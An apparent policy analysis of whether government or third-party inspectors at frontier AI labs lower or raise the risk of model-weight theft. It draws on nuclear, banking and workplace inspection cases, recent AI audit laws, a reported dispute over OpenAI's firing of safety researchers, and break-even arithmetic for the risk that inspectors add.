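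### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

Inspectors who are permanently on site can still miss a large problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the hot, pressurised water inside. The corrosion had gone on for years while the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant.

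According to Congress's audit office, which investigated the case in 2004, the inspectors had information about some of the signs, such as acid deposits on the lid and air filters clogged with acid, but weren't alarmed. They lacked either the specialist knowledge or the suspicion to interpret this evidence. At an AI lab, a generalist inspector could just as easily overlook a line in a log that would worry an expert in data theft. Resident inspectors therefore need regular visits from specialists, who may be more useful than additional residents.

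The plant's operator had also misled the regulator, the NRC. In autumn 2001, the NRC wanted plants of this type to check their lids for cracks by the end of the year, but the operator persuaded it to let Davis-Besse keep running until February. The operator later admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information during those discussions, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

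A lab could mislead an inspector without lying, by supplying accurate records of only its best-run systems or by agreeing to a review only when it expected a good result. Charnock and colleagues point out that a predictable schedule also gives a company time to select documents and influence what staff say. Unannounced checks would help, but labs might refuse them in a voluntary arrangement. Resident inspectors who can run their own searches at any time provide much of the same benefit.

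### Staff who are afraid to speak

An employee who knows about a weakness can save an inspector weeks of work by mentioning it. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about whether employees there would dare to do so.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI began looking for a leak after a news site described the design of its Astra model on 1 September. It suspected that the three had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on the METR investigation.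 Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the news site.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond contact with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's report in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a public statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but its use wasn't the only reason for the firings.

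The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked the company to remove almost a year earlier. The spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem. If Wang's account of the delay is right, the leftover access is the kind of weakness an inspector finds by comparing permissions with people's current jobs.

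OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. A lab has good reason to investigate when someone leaks a model's design, and The Free Press Journal mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. But the dismissals affect inspection whether or not they were fair, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversation with an outsider might get them fired too.

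Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and Balesni says some people worry that OpenAI will search their phones. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". These claims all come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, which says that many of its researchers work productively with outside groups. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers.

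Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would help staff speak candidly and would also protect secrets, since an employee with an approved way to report a weakness has less reason to use a private phone. The rules also have to specify who investigates employees' reports. In March 2007 a former security manager warned the NRC that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC passed the complaint to the plant's operator and closed the case after the operator found nothing wrong. The plant had resident inspectors, but the proof came in September, when a television station obtained a video that one of the guards had made of his sleeping colleagues. An AI inspectorate that hears of a security failure should investigate it with its own staff before it tells the lab's managers anything that could identify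 the person who complained.

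## How findings become pressure on the lab

A finding improves security only when the lab acts on it. If an inspector reports a weakness in January and the lab repairs it in December, a thief has had almost as long to use it as if nobody had noticed, and the inspector's report has been one more document to steal. In the first year, the reduction in theft risk is roughly

r = share of the risk that the findings cover × share of that risk that the lab repairs × share of the year left after the repairs

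If the findings cover 30% of the baseline theft risk and the lab's repairs remove two-thirds of that risk (both figures are invented), r is 15% when the repairs take three months and 5% when they take nine.

Labs have reason to fix security problems themselves, since the weights are among their most valuable property. But *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND review of security rules in other industries, points out that labs in a race may see security as slowing them down. A company also has too little reason to prevent failures that mostly harm outsiders. A lab will therefore usually make easy fixes when asked, but it may need pressure to make disruptive ones, such as taking weight access away from researchers who use it every day.

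### Five channels of pressure

| Channel | Can a voluntary evaluator use it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the team or its manager | Yes | The manager can put it off |
| Escalation to the board | Yes, if the lab agrees to a procedure | Directors may side with management |
| Publication | Yes, within the lab's redaction rights | Details of an open flaw help thieves |
| Report to a government agency | Only if the agreement or whistleblower law allows it | The agency may have no power to act |
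| Order or penalty | No, it takes a law | Officials use it slowly and seldom |

A simple request can get a problem fixed quickly. During METR's pilot at Anthropic, the company took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left subagents, the helpers that an AI agent starts for itself, unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix something. They want each lab to make one senior employee formally accountable for the response, and to send serious or unresolved findings to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This helps only if that body can overrule management and somebody notices that the repair hasn't happened. A resident inspector can check every week, while a visiting evaluator may not find out until the next visit.

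Publication is a strong threat in ordinary software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes the details, whether or not a fix exists. An inspector can't responsibly publish the details of a flaw in a lab's weight storage, only how serious it is and how long it has been open, though that would still embarrass the lab. Even that much depends on the contract. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues also describe an exit clause that would let a lab block publication of the findings altogether, so an evaluator who had signed one couldn't credibly threaten to publish them.

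A voluntary agreement could also name a government agency to receive the most serious findings largely unredacted. Charnock and colleagues favour this as a last resort, but they expect it to be hard to arrange while labs can decline to host evaluators. Government inspectors need no such clause because they already report to an agency.

A lab could promise in advance to narrow access to the weights whenever a serious flaw goes unfixed for more than, say, 30 days. This would work a little like an order, but no law would back it. If the lab broke the promise, the evaluator could only sue or leave, and either would probably end the inspection.

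### Which laws could force a repair

Illinois passed the first US law that requires outside audits of frontier labs. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. The audit must assess the company's internal controls in detail, but the company may redact the report to protect its cybersecurity (DLA Piper, 2026). The state attorney general and the emergency management agency receive the redacted version, so they may never see the security findings.

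They also have little to threaten a lab with. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lab with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives failing to publish or send in required documents as an example of what the state can penalise, but it isn't clear that the state could also penalise a lab for leaving a weakness unrepaired. The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for the lab's own safety framework, so if that framework leaves the most sophisticated insiders out of scope, as Anthropic's did in 2025, the audit may leave them out too.

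The law requires labs to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to model weights among these incidents. The weights may already have been stolen by the time a lab reports, but having to report a theft gives the lab a somewhat stronger reason to prevent one.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI doesn't require audits, and there too only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, as Wilson Sonsini explains. In September 2026 the state adopted a scheme based on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI companies' safety practices. A verifier can withhold its approval, which may hurt a lab's finances or reputation, but it has no official power to order a repair.

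The European Union has stronger formal powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce such duties. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, ask for corrective measures, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for the lab with $20 billion in turnover. But the Commission has no resident inspectors, so it may not learn of a weakness until after a theft. Withdrawing a model from the European market also leaves its weights on the same servers, which are mostly in the United States. The Act may also not cover a model that a lab uses only internally.

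The main proposal in Washington is the FRONTIER Act, which was still before a House committee in September 2026. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a lab's development, deployment or internal use of a model after a written finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). A Secretary might well use that power after a theft, or if one were plainly under way. It would be hard to use against a lab with five leftover accounts that can copy the weights, because the risk is serious but not obviously imminent, and stopping a model is out of proportion to the fault. For everyday oversight, the bill relies on licensed verifiers, who would judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate, and on auditors, who would certify that the company follows it. Foundation for American Innovation's *The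 FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this division because it reserves the department for emergencies. But the bill leaves out the most useful tool for weight security, a modest order to fix a fault by a deadline.

The White House accord is voluntary, so it adds no such power. An American official who learned today of a security flaw in how a lab stores its model weights would have to rely mostly on persuasion to get it fixed.

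### Evidence that inspection changes behaviour

No study has measured whether inspectors reduce theft from AI labs. The best causal evidence comes from workplaces and banks.

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from lists of workplaces in high-hazard industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used this to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Random selection matters because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble, which makes inspected workplaces look worse than the rest. The inspected group later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign that the inspections cost jobs, reduced sales or drove companies out of business.

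Kandrac and Schlusche studied what happens when supervision weakens. In 1983 the regulator of America's savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the office's supervisory staff didn't move, so for a time the associations in that region received much less scrutiny, for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. They grew faster and made riskier loans than associations elsewhere, and their failures cost more.

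Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser studied banks that get extra attention from supervisors. Federal Reserve supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each Fed district, so a bank that is among the largest in its district gets more scrutiny than a bank of the same size in a district with many larger banks. When the researchers matched such banks, the more closely supervised ones held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns. They didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

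The three studies found effects in the same direction, and the two that tested for economic damage found none. But all the inspectors and supervisors in them worked for agencies with legal powers, so the results support government inspection backed by penalties much more strongly than they support an evaluator who can only make requests.

### How far accidents and bank losses resemble theft

The bank studies are relevant to labs in one respect. A lab that postpones a security project to release a model sooner is taking a risk for profit, much as banks do. If supervision restrains this kind of risk-taking at banks, it probably does so at labs too.

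The difference is that a machine without a guard doesn't go looking for another worker to injure when someone installs the guard, whereas a thief who finds one way closed tries the next. Imagine a lab with ten weaknesses, each of which independently gives an attacker a 10% chance of reaching the weights. If he tries all ten, he succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Repairing five of the ten weaknesses lowers the attacker's chance of success to 41%, a 37% reduction. If the attacker is skilled enough to have an even chance with each weakness, the same repairs lower his chance of success only from 99.9% to 96.9%. Accidents would fall by about half in both cases if each weakness caused its own share of them. Partial repairs therefore help a good deal against criminals but little against the most capable states, at least until the lab has repaired nearly all the weaknesses.

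Workplace inspectors can also learn from injury statistics. A lab may go years without a theft, or have one without noticing, so neither the lab nor its inspectors could tell from outcomes whether they had reduced the risk by 9% or not at all. It would be a mistake to use the 9.4% figure from California in a calculation about weight theft. The study makes it plausible that r is above zero, but gives no reason to expect it to be very large.

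### What RAND found in other industries

Mitch and colleagues come closer to the subject because they reviewed security rules, in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, payment cards and defence contracting. They relied on case studies and interviews, without control groups.

Companies left to certify themselves often don't do what they certify. For years, US health-care organisations assessed their own compliance with data-protection rules. When the government began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors also vouched for their own security. In 2019, auditors checked a number of them and found problems including missing multifactor authentication, the second proof of identity that stops a thief who has only a password. Many contractors now have to pass an outside assessment to win contracts. These failures involved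 routine protections that the companies knew about, which suggests that an inspector at a lab could help just by checking whether promised measures exist.

Voluntary reliability standards for the electricity grid had similar trouble. An industry body promoted them for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them. The body itself asked Congress for legal powers and got them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

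Regulators with strong powers rarely use them. In most of the cases, a company that failed an inspection had to agree to a repair plan with deadlines, and penalties came only after serious, repeated or wilful violations. The prospect of penalties still gave companies more reason to keep to the plan. Some agencies were also short of staff. The number of investigators enforcing the health-data rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while complaints rose.

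For AI, Mitch and colleagues rate mandatory government standards as the option that would achieve the most security and place the heaviest burden on companies. Their version includes inspections, government-run penetration tests, graduated penalties and the power to suspend operations. They acknowledge that there is too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were to show which approach works best, so the ratings are informed judgement.

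### The warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Officials already knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems when it collapsed in March 2023. The bank served technology start-ups and had grown very quickly. In late 2021 Federal Reserve supervisors warned it about weaknesses in how it managed liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. In 2022 they lowered their rating of its management. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

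The Federal Reserve published a review of its own performance that April. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to repairs, but never delivered it. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting. Supervisors were also slow to recognise the danger that rising interest rates posed to the bank's investments, and raised a formal finding about it only in November 2022.

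These supervisors had legal powers, access to records and plenty of findings, but no point at which the bank had to act on a finding. A list of 31 items can even reduce pressure, because a company can report progress on the easy ones while the dangerous one stays open. An AI inspectorate could avoid some of this by ranking its findings, setting a deadline for each serious one, and deciding beforehand what happens if the lab misses it. For example, the lab might have to limit access to the weights to a handful of people until it fixes the flaw. That would protect the weights immediately and, because it would inconvenience researchers, give the lab a reason to hurry.

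Supervisors had months to save the bank, but a thief who uses one of the open findings may need only a few days, and there may be nothing like a bank run to show that something has gone wrong.

### How inspection can make a lab less secure

Capture can begin soon after an inspector arrives. In a 2009 review for the New York Fed, Columbia finance professor David Beim examined why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. Michael Bennett, in an essay on continuous supervision, separates material capture, such as the hope of a better-paid job at the company, from cultural capture, which comes from daily contact with impressive people. Both seem plausible at a frontier lab. An inspector who has become friends with the security team may accept a third postponement of a fix that a stranger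 would refuse.

Who chooses and pays the inspector also matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories went on to pollute less. Illinois will also have AI companies hire their own auditors. The law requires screening for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That should exclude the worst cases, but the Gujarat results suggest that letting companies choose and pay their auditors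 is itself a large part of the problem. The same concern applies to Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture.

A captured or overstretched inspector can do harm by giving false reassurance. Mitch and colleagues describe the scanning tools that check whether businesses handling payment cards meet the industry's security standard. Independent tests found that some scanners missed known vulnerabilities, so businesses with serious flaws received certificates. A lab with a clean inspection report might likewise postpone a costly security project, and its board and the government might stop asking questions. If that raises the baseline theft risk by more than the inspectors' findings lower it, r is negative, and the lab would have been safer without inspectors.

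Inspection also takes up the time of people who could be making repairs. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of six inspectors makes two requests a week and that each request takes a lab engineer ten hours. A security department of 60 could spare the resulting 120 hours a week, which is the work of three full-time engineers. But if half the requests concern the weight store and only four engineers understand it, those four lose 60 of their 160 weekly hours, more than a third. Inspectors who run their own searches take up much less of the lab's time than inspectors who ask for documents, which is a practical reason to give inspectors read-only access to the logs.

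Rules that list exact measures make this worse. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under such rules may complete the checklist and assume they are secure. Rules that state only the goal leave more room for good engineering, but someone competent then has to judge whether the company's plan is adequate. That should be affordable for a handful of labs, though it wouldn't be for the roughly one million organisations under the US health-data rules.

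### Wills, Bennett and Leicht on who should supervise

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues for officials who can both gather information and decide how to act on it. He wants the law to bar companies from training the largest models unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors could begin with informal advice, then delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. This would fill the gap in current law, because an official could demand a specific fix without declaring an emergency. Companies would also have a reason to be open, because cooperation could earn them lighter treatment.

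Wills concedes that supervisors can use their discretion arbitrarily, that industry may capture them, and that their access to company information makes them a target for hackers. In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal. Protecting model weights seems to meet that condition better than most areas of regulation, since a fixed list of controls soon goes out of date and attackers can read it.

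Bennett replies to critics that most complaints about supervision apply even more to the alternatives. Companies can hide far more from somebody who reads an annual report than from a resident supervisor. He makes an exception for capture, which close and confidential contact does make worse, and borrows remedies from Wills. Besides rotation and cooling-off periods, these include examining the same issue at several companies at once, having more than one agency supervise the same company, and appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions. Examining several companies at once looks the most useful for weight security, because it shows when one lab lags behind the others. Having more than one agency supervise a lab would protect against capture but add to the risk of theft, because more people would have access and there would be more archives.

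Bennett also doubts that supervisors of AI companies need to be based on site permanently, except perhaps to study the models closely, because bank supervisors do so much of their work remotely. If he is right, supervisors could put most of the same pressure on a lab with fewer outsiders in the building, although stolen credentials would then be a bigger worry.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants the government to send independent evaluators into the labs instead of its own staff. He gives four reasons:

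- The government lacks the experts, while groups such as METR already have them and can hire quickly.
- Several departments are competing to control AI policy. Expertise that sits in the losing department would go to waste, but an outside group can work for whichever one wins.
- Lab employees know and trust the evaluators. If officials joined an internal chat channel, he expects that it would go quiet.
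- Officials with a permanent place inside private companies would resemble the Chinese Communist Party's practice, so he prefers a layer of separation.

The third reason is persuasive for finding weaknesses, because inspectors learn so much from conversation, though the dismissals at OpenAI suggest that employees can be afraid to talk to friendly evaluators too. Familiarity also makes capture more likely. Leicht accepts this, but thinks evaluators will be more willing to be tough once the government guarantees their access, because labs will no longer decide whether to invite them back. He also admits that someone in government would have to oversee the evaluators, which would still require some official expertise.

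Leicht would prefer a law but doesn't expect Congress to pass one in time. Under his scheme, a White House official would hear from the evaluators, call the lab's chief executive and say what should change. Leicht calls this objectionable and perhaps not quite constitutional, but believes that labs would comply if they were preparing to go public or worried about their standing with the administration. He may well be right about dramatic incidents, and a call takes less time than the seven months that bank supervisors spent on an agreement they never delivered. But calls are a poor way to deal with ordinary security findings, because the White House won't phone a chief executive about an access key that should have expired, and a lab in political favour could expect fewer calls.

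Leicht's and Wills's proposals can be combined, because the people who find a weakness don't have to be the people who order the repair. Evaluators could do most of the searching, while a small group of cleared officials received only the serious findings and had the legal power to set deadlines. That would limit how many government staff know each lab's defences in detail. But much of the access would remain with people the government hasn't vetted, unless it cleared the evaluators too.

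## When inspection lowers the risk of theft and when it raises it

Officials and outside evaluators would both bring a lab some risk and some benefit, and the rule that r × B must be larger than i is a quick way to weigh the two. The rule is accurate enough for a few carefully vetted people but slightly off for a large or badly vetted team, so the exact version is worth working out.

### The break-even formula

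A lab without inspectors gets through a year without a theft with probability 1 − B. If inspectors remove a share r of the baseline risk, the chance of a theft by the old routes drops to B(1 − r). The lab also needs a year in which nobody steals the weights through the inspectors or their records, which has probability 1 − i. If the two routes are independent, the chance of avoiding both is the product, and the yearly risk is

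1 − (1 − B(1 − r)) × (1 − i)

The lab breaks even when this equals B, the risk it had before:

1. Set the chances of a theft-free year equal: (1 − B(1 − r)) × (1 − i) = 1 − B
2. Divide by 1 − i and rearrange: B(1 − r) = (B − i) / (1 − i)
3. Divide by B: 1 − r = (B − i) / (B(1 − i))
4. Solve for r, which gives the break-even reduction:

r* = (1 − B)i / (B(1 − i))

If i equals B, r* is 100%. If i is larger than B, the lab can't break even, because its risk would be higher than before even if the inspectors closed every other route.

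Independence means that a theft by one route doesn't change the chance of a theft by the other. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman 2006) sorts related failures into those where one failure causes another and those that share an outside cause. A shared cause might be a foreign government that makes the lab a top priority, so that both routes become more dangerous in the same years. This has little effect on the formula's accuracy, because even in the worst case for inspection, where the two kinds of theft never fall in the same year, r* is i / B, the rough rule. Cases where one failure causes another need more care. If an outsider uses a stolen inspection report to break in, that theft belongs in i, but anyone who counts only disloyal inspectors will leave it out.

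### Four illustrative cases

The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates for any real lab, and they leave out stolen records.

| Inspectors | Added risk (i) | r* if B is 5% | r* if B is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, each with p = 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 1.1% | 12% |
| Twenty with broad access, each with p = 1 in 1,000 | 1.98% | 38% | Impossible |

The six inspectors add the same 0.06 percentage points of risk at both labs. To offset this at the first lab, they must cut the baseline risk from 5% to about 4.94%, which one good repair might do. At the second, they must cut it from 0.5% to 0.44%, a reduction of about an eighth. The twenty riskier inspectors would leave the second lab with a risk of 1.98%, about four times its risk without them, even if they closed every other route to theft.

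The better a lab's security, the harder it is for inspection to remove more risk of theft than it adds. The remaining flaws at a secure lab are also harder to find, which lowers r when it needs to be higher.

But the table slightly understates the case for inspection at the secure lab, because it keeps i fixed while B falls. A lab with a B of 0.5% can't have more than about 50 people whose p is 1 in 10,000, even if no outsider could ever get in. It must have strong controls on its own staff, such as two-person approval, and the same controls would restrain the inspectors. If the controls cut i and B by the same factor, r* barely changes. The difficulty applies mostly to dangers that the lab's defences can't reduce, such as inspection records on somebody else's computers.

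### What anyone knows about B

Published forecasts estimate something similar to B, but not B itself. In May 2026, the play-money Manifold market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights...* gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose a theft of weights in a cyberattack before 2027. If the four labs were equally exposed and independent, and the price covered only the remaining eight months, this would imply a chance of about 12% for each lab, or 18% a year. That estimate deserves a heavy discount, since little play money changed hands and any theft since the market opened would count. On the other hand, the market excludes thefts by insiders and thefts that nobody notices.

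In September, fourteen forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...* put the chance at 7% that the agents behind July's attack on Hugging Face will be confirmed to have also taken OpenAI's weights. This forecast covers a single event, so it can't be turned into a yearly rate of theft.

*Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, gives a definition that is more useful here than either market. A lab has reached a security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attempt of under two months by the matching kind of attacker. Such a lab has a B of 5% if it faces one such attempt a year, and about 26% if it faces six. For B to be 0.5% instead of 5%, attempts would have to be ten times rarer or the defences ten times less likely to fail. A state attacker would succeed more than 5% of the time against a lab built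 to stop criminals. Dean also polled security professionals on whether a state would steal a leading US model before 2030, and took their strong consensus as a sign that labs are far from able to prevent it. For a lab near SL3 that foreign states want to rob, a B of 5% therefore seems more realistic than 0.5%, and the true figure could be well above 5%.

RAND asked experts to score 38 ways of attacking a lab, but each score is the likelihood that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic defences. Estimating B from these scores would require counting the operations and adjusting for each lab's actual security. The experts also agreed much less about the most capable attackers, who matter most at a secure lab.

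The other inputs vary in quality. The number of inspectors is known once it is announced. The p of a cleared official is based on counts of known American spies, but the corrections for undetected spies and for attractive targets are guesses. One case, the email breach at the Comptroller's office, supports the guess that an inspectorate might suffer a serious break-in about once a decade. The chance that the thief would find something that lets him reach the weights is a matter of judgement alone. The evidence for r consists of a few findings from short pilots, plus studies of workplaces and banks. The political scientist Scott Sagan said at CISAC's *Insider Threats Panel* (2017) that he and the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn had found a lack of good empirical work on insider threats.

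### How many inspectors are enough

Sagan and Bunn had come to that view after arguing in print about guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards could make a plant less secure. More guards make it more likely that one of them works for the attackers, and each may try less hard if he expects the others to do the job.

Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) showed how much the effect of adding guards depends on the model's assumptions. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard, the force's overall effectiveness still peaked and declined, but never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force became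 almost perfectly effective and stayed so as it grew. Bunn concluded that there was no public data on how guards really affect each other's effectiveness, and suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear plants already undergo.

A similar calculation for inspectors assumes, plausibly, that each new inspector finds less than the last. Suppose that inspection could remove at most 20% of the baseline risk, B, and that each inspector finds a fifth of what the others have missed (both numbers are invented). The first inspector then removes 4% of B, the second 3.2%, and so on, while each adds the same risk, p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the last inspector to remove more risk than he adds is the fourteenth at a weaker lab, where B is 5%, and the fourth at a stronger lab, where B is 0.5%. If p is 1 in 1,000, the best number of inspectors is four at the weaker lab and none at the stronger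 one.

Six inspectors provide most of the benefit. At the weaker lab, they lower the yearly risk of theft from 5% to 4.32%, and eight more would lower it only to 4.18%. An inspectorate could test the assumption of diminishing returns by planting harmless flaws in a test system and counting how many each size of team finds.

The calculation also assumes that the fourteenth inspector is as trustworthy as the first. Bunn thought that pressure to hire guards quickly might weaken background checks, and interviews with guards suggested that this was happening at some American plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Vetting for security clearances also often becomes less reliable when more people need them, according to the scholar interviewed in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*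 built this effect into a simulation of Sagan's argument. The number of infiltrators was the number of guards times the chance of infiltration, which rose as hiring exceeded the organisation's capacity to supervise its guards. Security improved at first, then declined before reaching the target.

Going from the six inspectors to the twenty in the four cases makes i about 33 times as large, because the team is 3.3 times as big and p is ten times as high. Good inspectors are also scarce. Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes the US government's AI teams as typically small and overextended, with most of the country's AI security talent outside government. Fourteen inspectors at each of five labs would take 70 specialists, and a government in a hurry might well lower its standards to find them.

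Bunn also saw advantages in a larger guard force. Guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight, and one turncoat does less harm in a large force than in a small one. Neither point applies to inspectors. They don't fight off attackers, and one spy can do as much harm in a team of twenty as in a team of six. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any dangerous task, but that matters less at a lab, where the second person should be an employee anyway.

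### Access, vetting and records

The next table starts from the six inspectors at 1 in 10,000 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | r* if B is 5% | r* if B is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 12% |
| Twenty inspectors instead of six | 3.8% | 40% |
| Weaker vetting, p = 1 in 1,000 | 11% | Impossible |
| Narrower access, p = 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Stolen records add 0.1% a year | 3.0% | 32% |

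An inspector without access to the weights can still help somebody else copy them, so his p doesn't fall to zero. If it falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, six inspectors add 0.054 percentage points less risk. Giving them access is then worthwhile only if it lets them remove a further 1.1% of the baseline risk at the weaker lab, or 11% at the stronger one. Testing the servers that run the model might remove 1.1%. It is hard to think of anything that would remove 11%, since most security questions concern the controls around the weights.

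Thorough vetting takes time, and the lab's flaws remain unfixed while inspectors wait for clearance. Suppose that six inspectors would remove 10% of a B of 5%, that clearance takes eight months, and that each inspector's p is 1 in 1,000 until then. If they start work at once, they remove about 0.33 percentage points of risk over those eight months but add 0.40, so waiting is slightly better. Starting at once is better if their p without clearance is below about 1 in 1,200. At the lab with a B of 0.5%, they would remove only 0.03 points over the same period, so waiting is clearly better. An inspectorate could also let new inspectors read documents in a supervised room until their clearance arrives.

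A badly protected archive of inspection records nearly triples the break-even reduction, even if all six inspectors are honest. Keeping detailed findings at the lab removes most of that increase and barely limits what the inspectors can discover, so it is probably the improvement in the table with the smallest drawback.

### When repairs lag

Inspectors add risk from their first day but remove none until the lab repairs something. Suppose their findings cover 30% of the baseline risk, B, and repairs remove two-thirds of that. If B is 5%, six inspectors lower the net risk over their first year even if the repairs take eleven months. If B is 0.5%, they do so only if the lab finishes the repairs in less than five months. If stolen records add another 0.1 percentage points of risk at that second lab, the inspectors can't lower the net risk in the first year, however fast the repairs are.

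The same arithmetic implies that legal powers matter most when B is low. If every repair takes six months, the lab with a B of 5% has to remove only 8% of the risk that the findings cover, so evaluators who can only make requests would probably be enough. The lab with a B of 0.5% has to remove 80%, so it would have to act on nearly every finding, including the ones that annoy its researchers, and requests alone may not achieve that.

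Repairs keep lowering the risk in later years, so inspection can be worthwhile even if it raises the risk in the first year. At the more secure lab, a repair that takes a full year and then removes 20% of the baseline risk saves 0.1 points a year from then on, while the six inspectors add 0.06 points a year. The total risk removed matches the total added halfway through the third year. But RAND expected that some defences against the strongest states might take five years to develop and put in place. If inspectors did nothing in that time except press for one such project, the lab would take twelve and a half years to break even, long after today's weights had stopped being worth stealing. Inspectors at a secure lab therefore need to keep finding smaller faults that the lab can fix in weeks.

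Such faults may be common. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive in September 2026, experts thought basic security failures were likely to be the biggest cause of problems including the theft of model weights. If they are right, inspectors who check routine controls could reduce the risk by a larger share than the cautious figures used here.

### When the attacker picks the weakest person

A foreign intelligence service that makes one careful recruitment attempt a year will choose whoever is most likely to agree. If an employee has a 2% chance of agreeing and delivering the weights, six inspectors with a 1% chance each add no risk, so any theft that inspection prevents lowers the overall risk.

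If one inspector has a 5% chance of being corrupted and the other five are incorruptible, the service switches to him. At a lab with a B of 5%, the inspectors would then have to close every other route to theft, or the overall risk would rise. This is far worse than when all six had a 1% chance each, even though the team's average chance is lower.

Against this kind of attacker, the size of the team hardly matters, and an inspectorate should focus its vetting on its most doubtful member. This is a reason to move inspectors readily to posts with less access, for example when they run into debt or hide a foreign contact. It is also another reason to let a lab object to a particular inspector, as long as a neutral party judges the objection.

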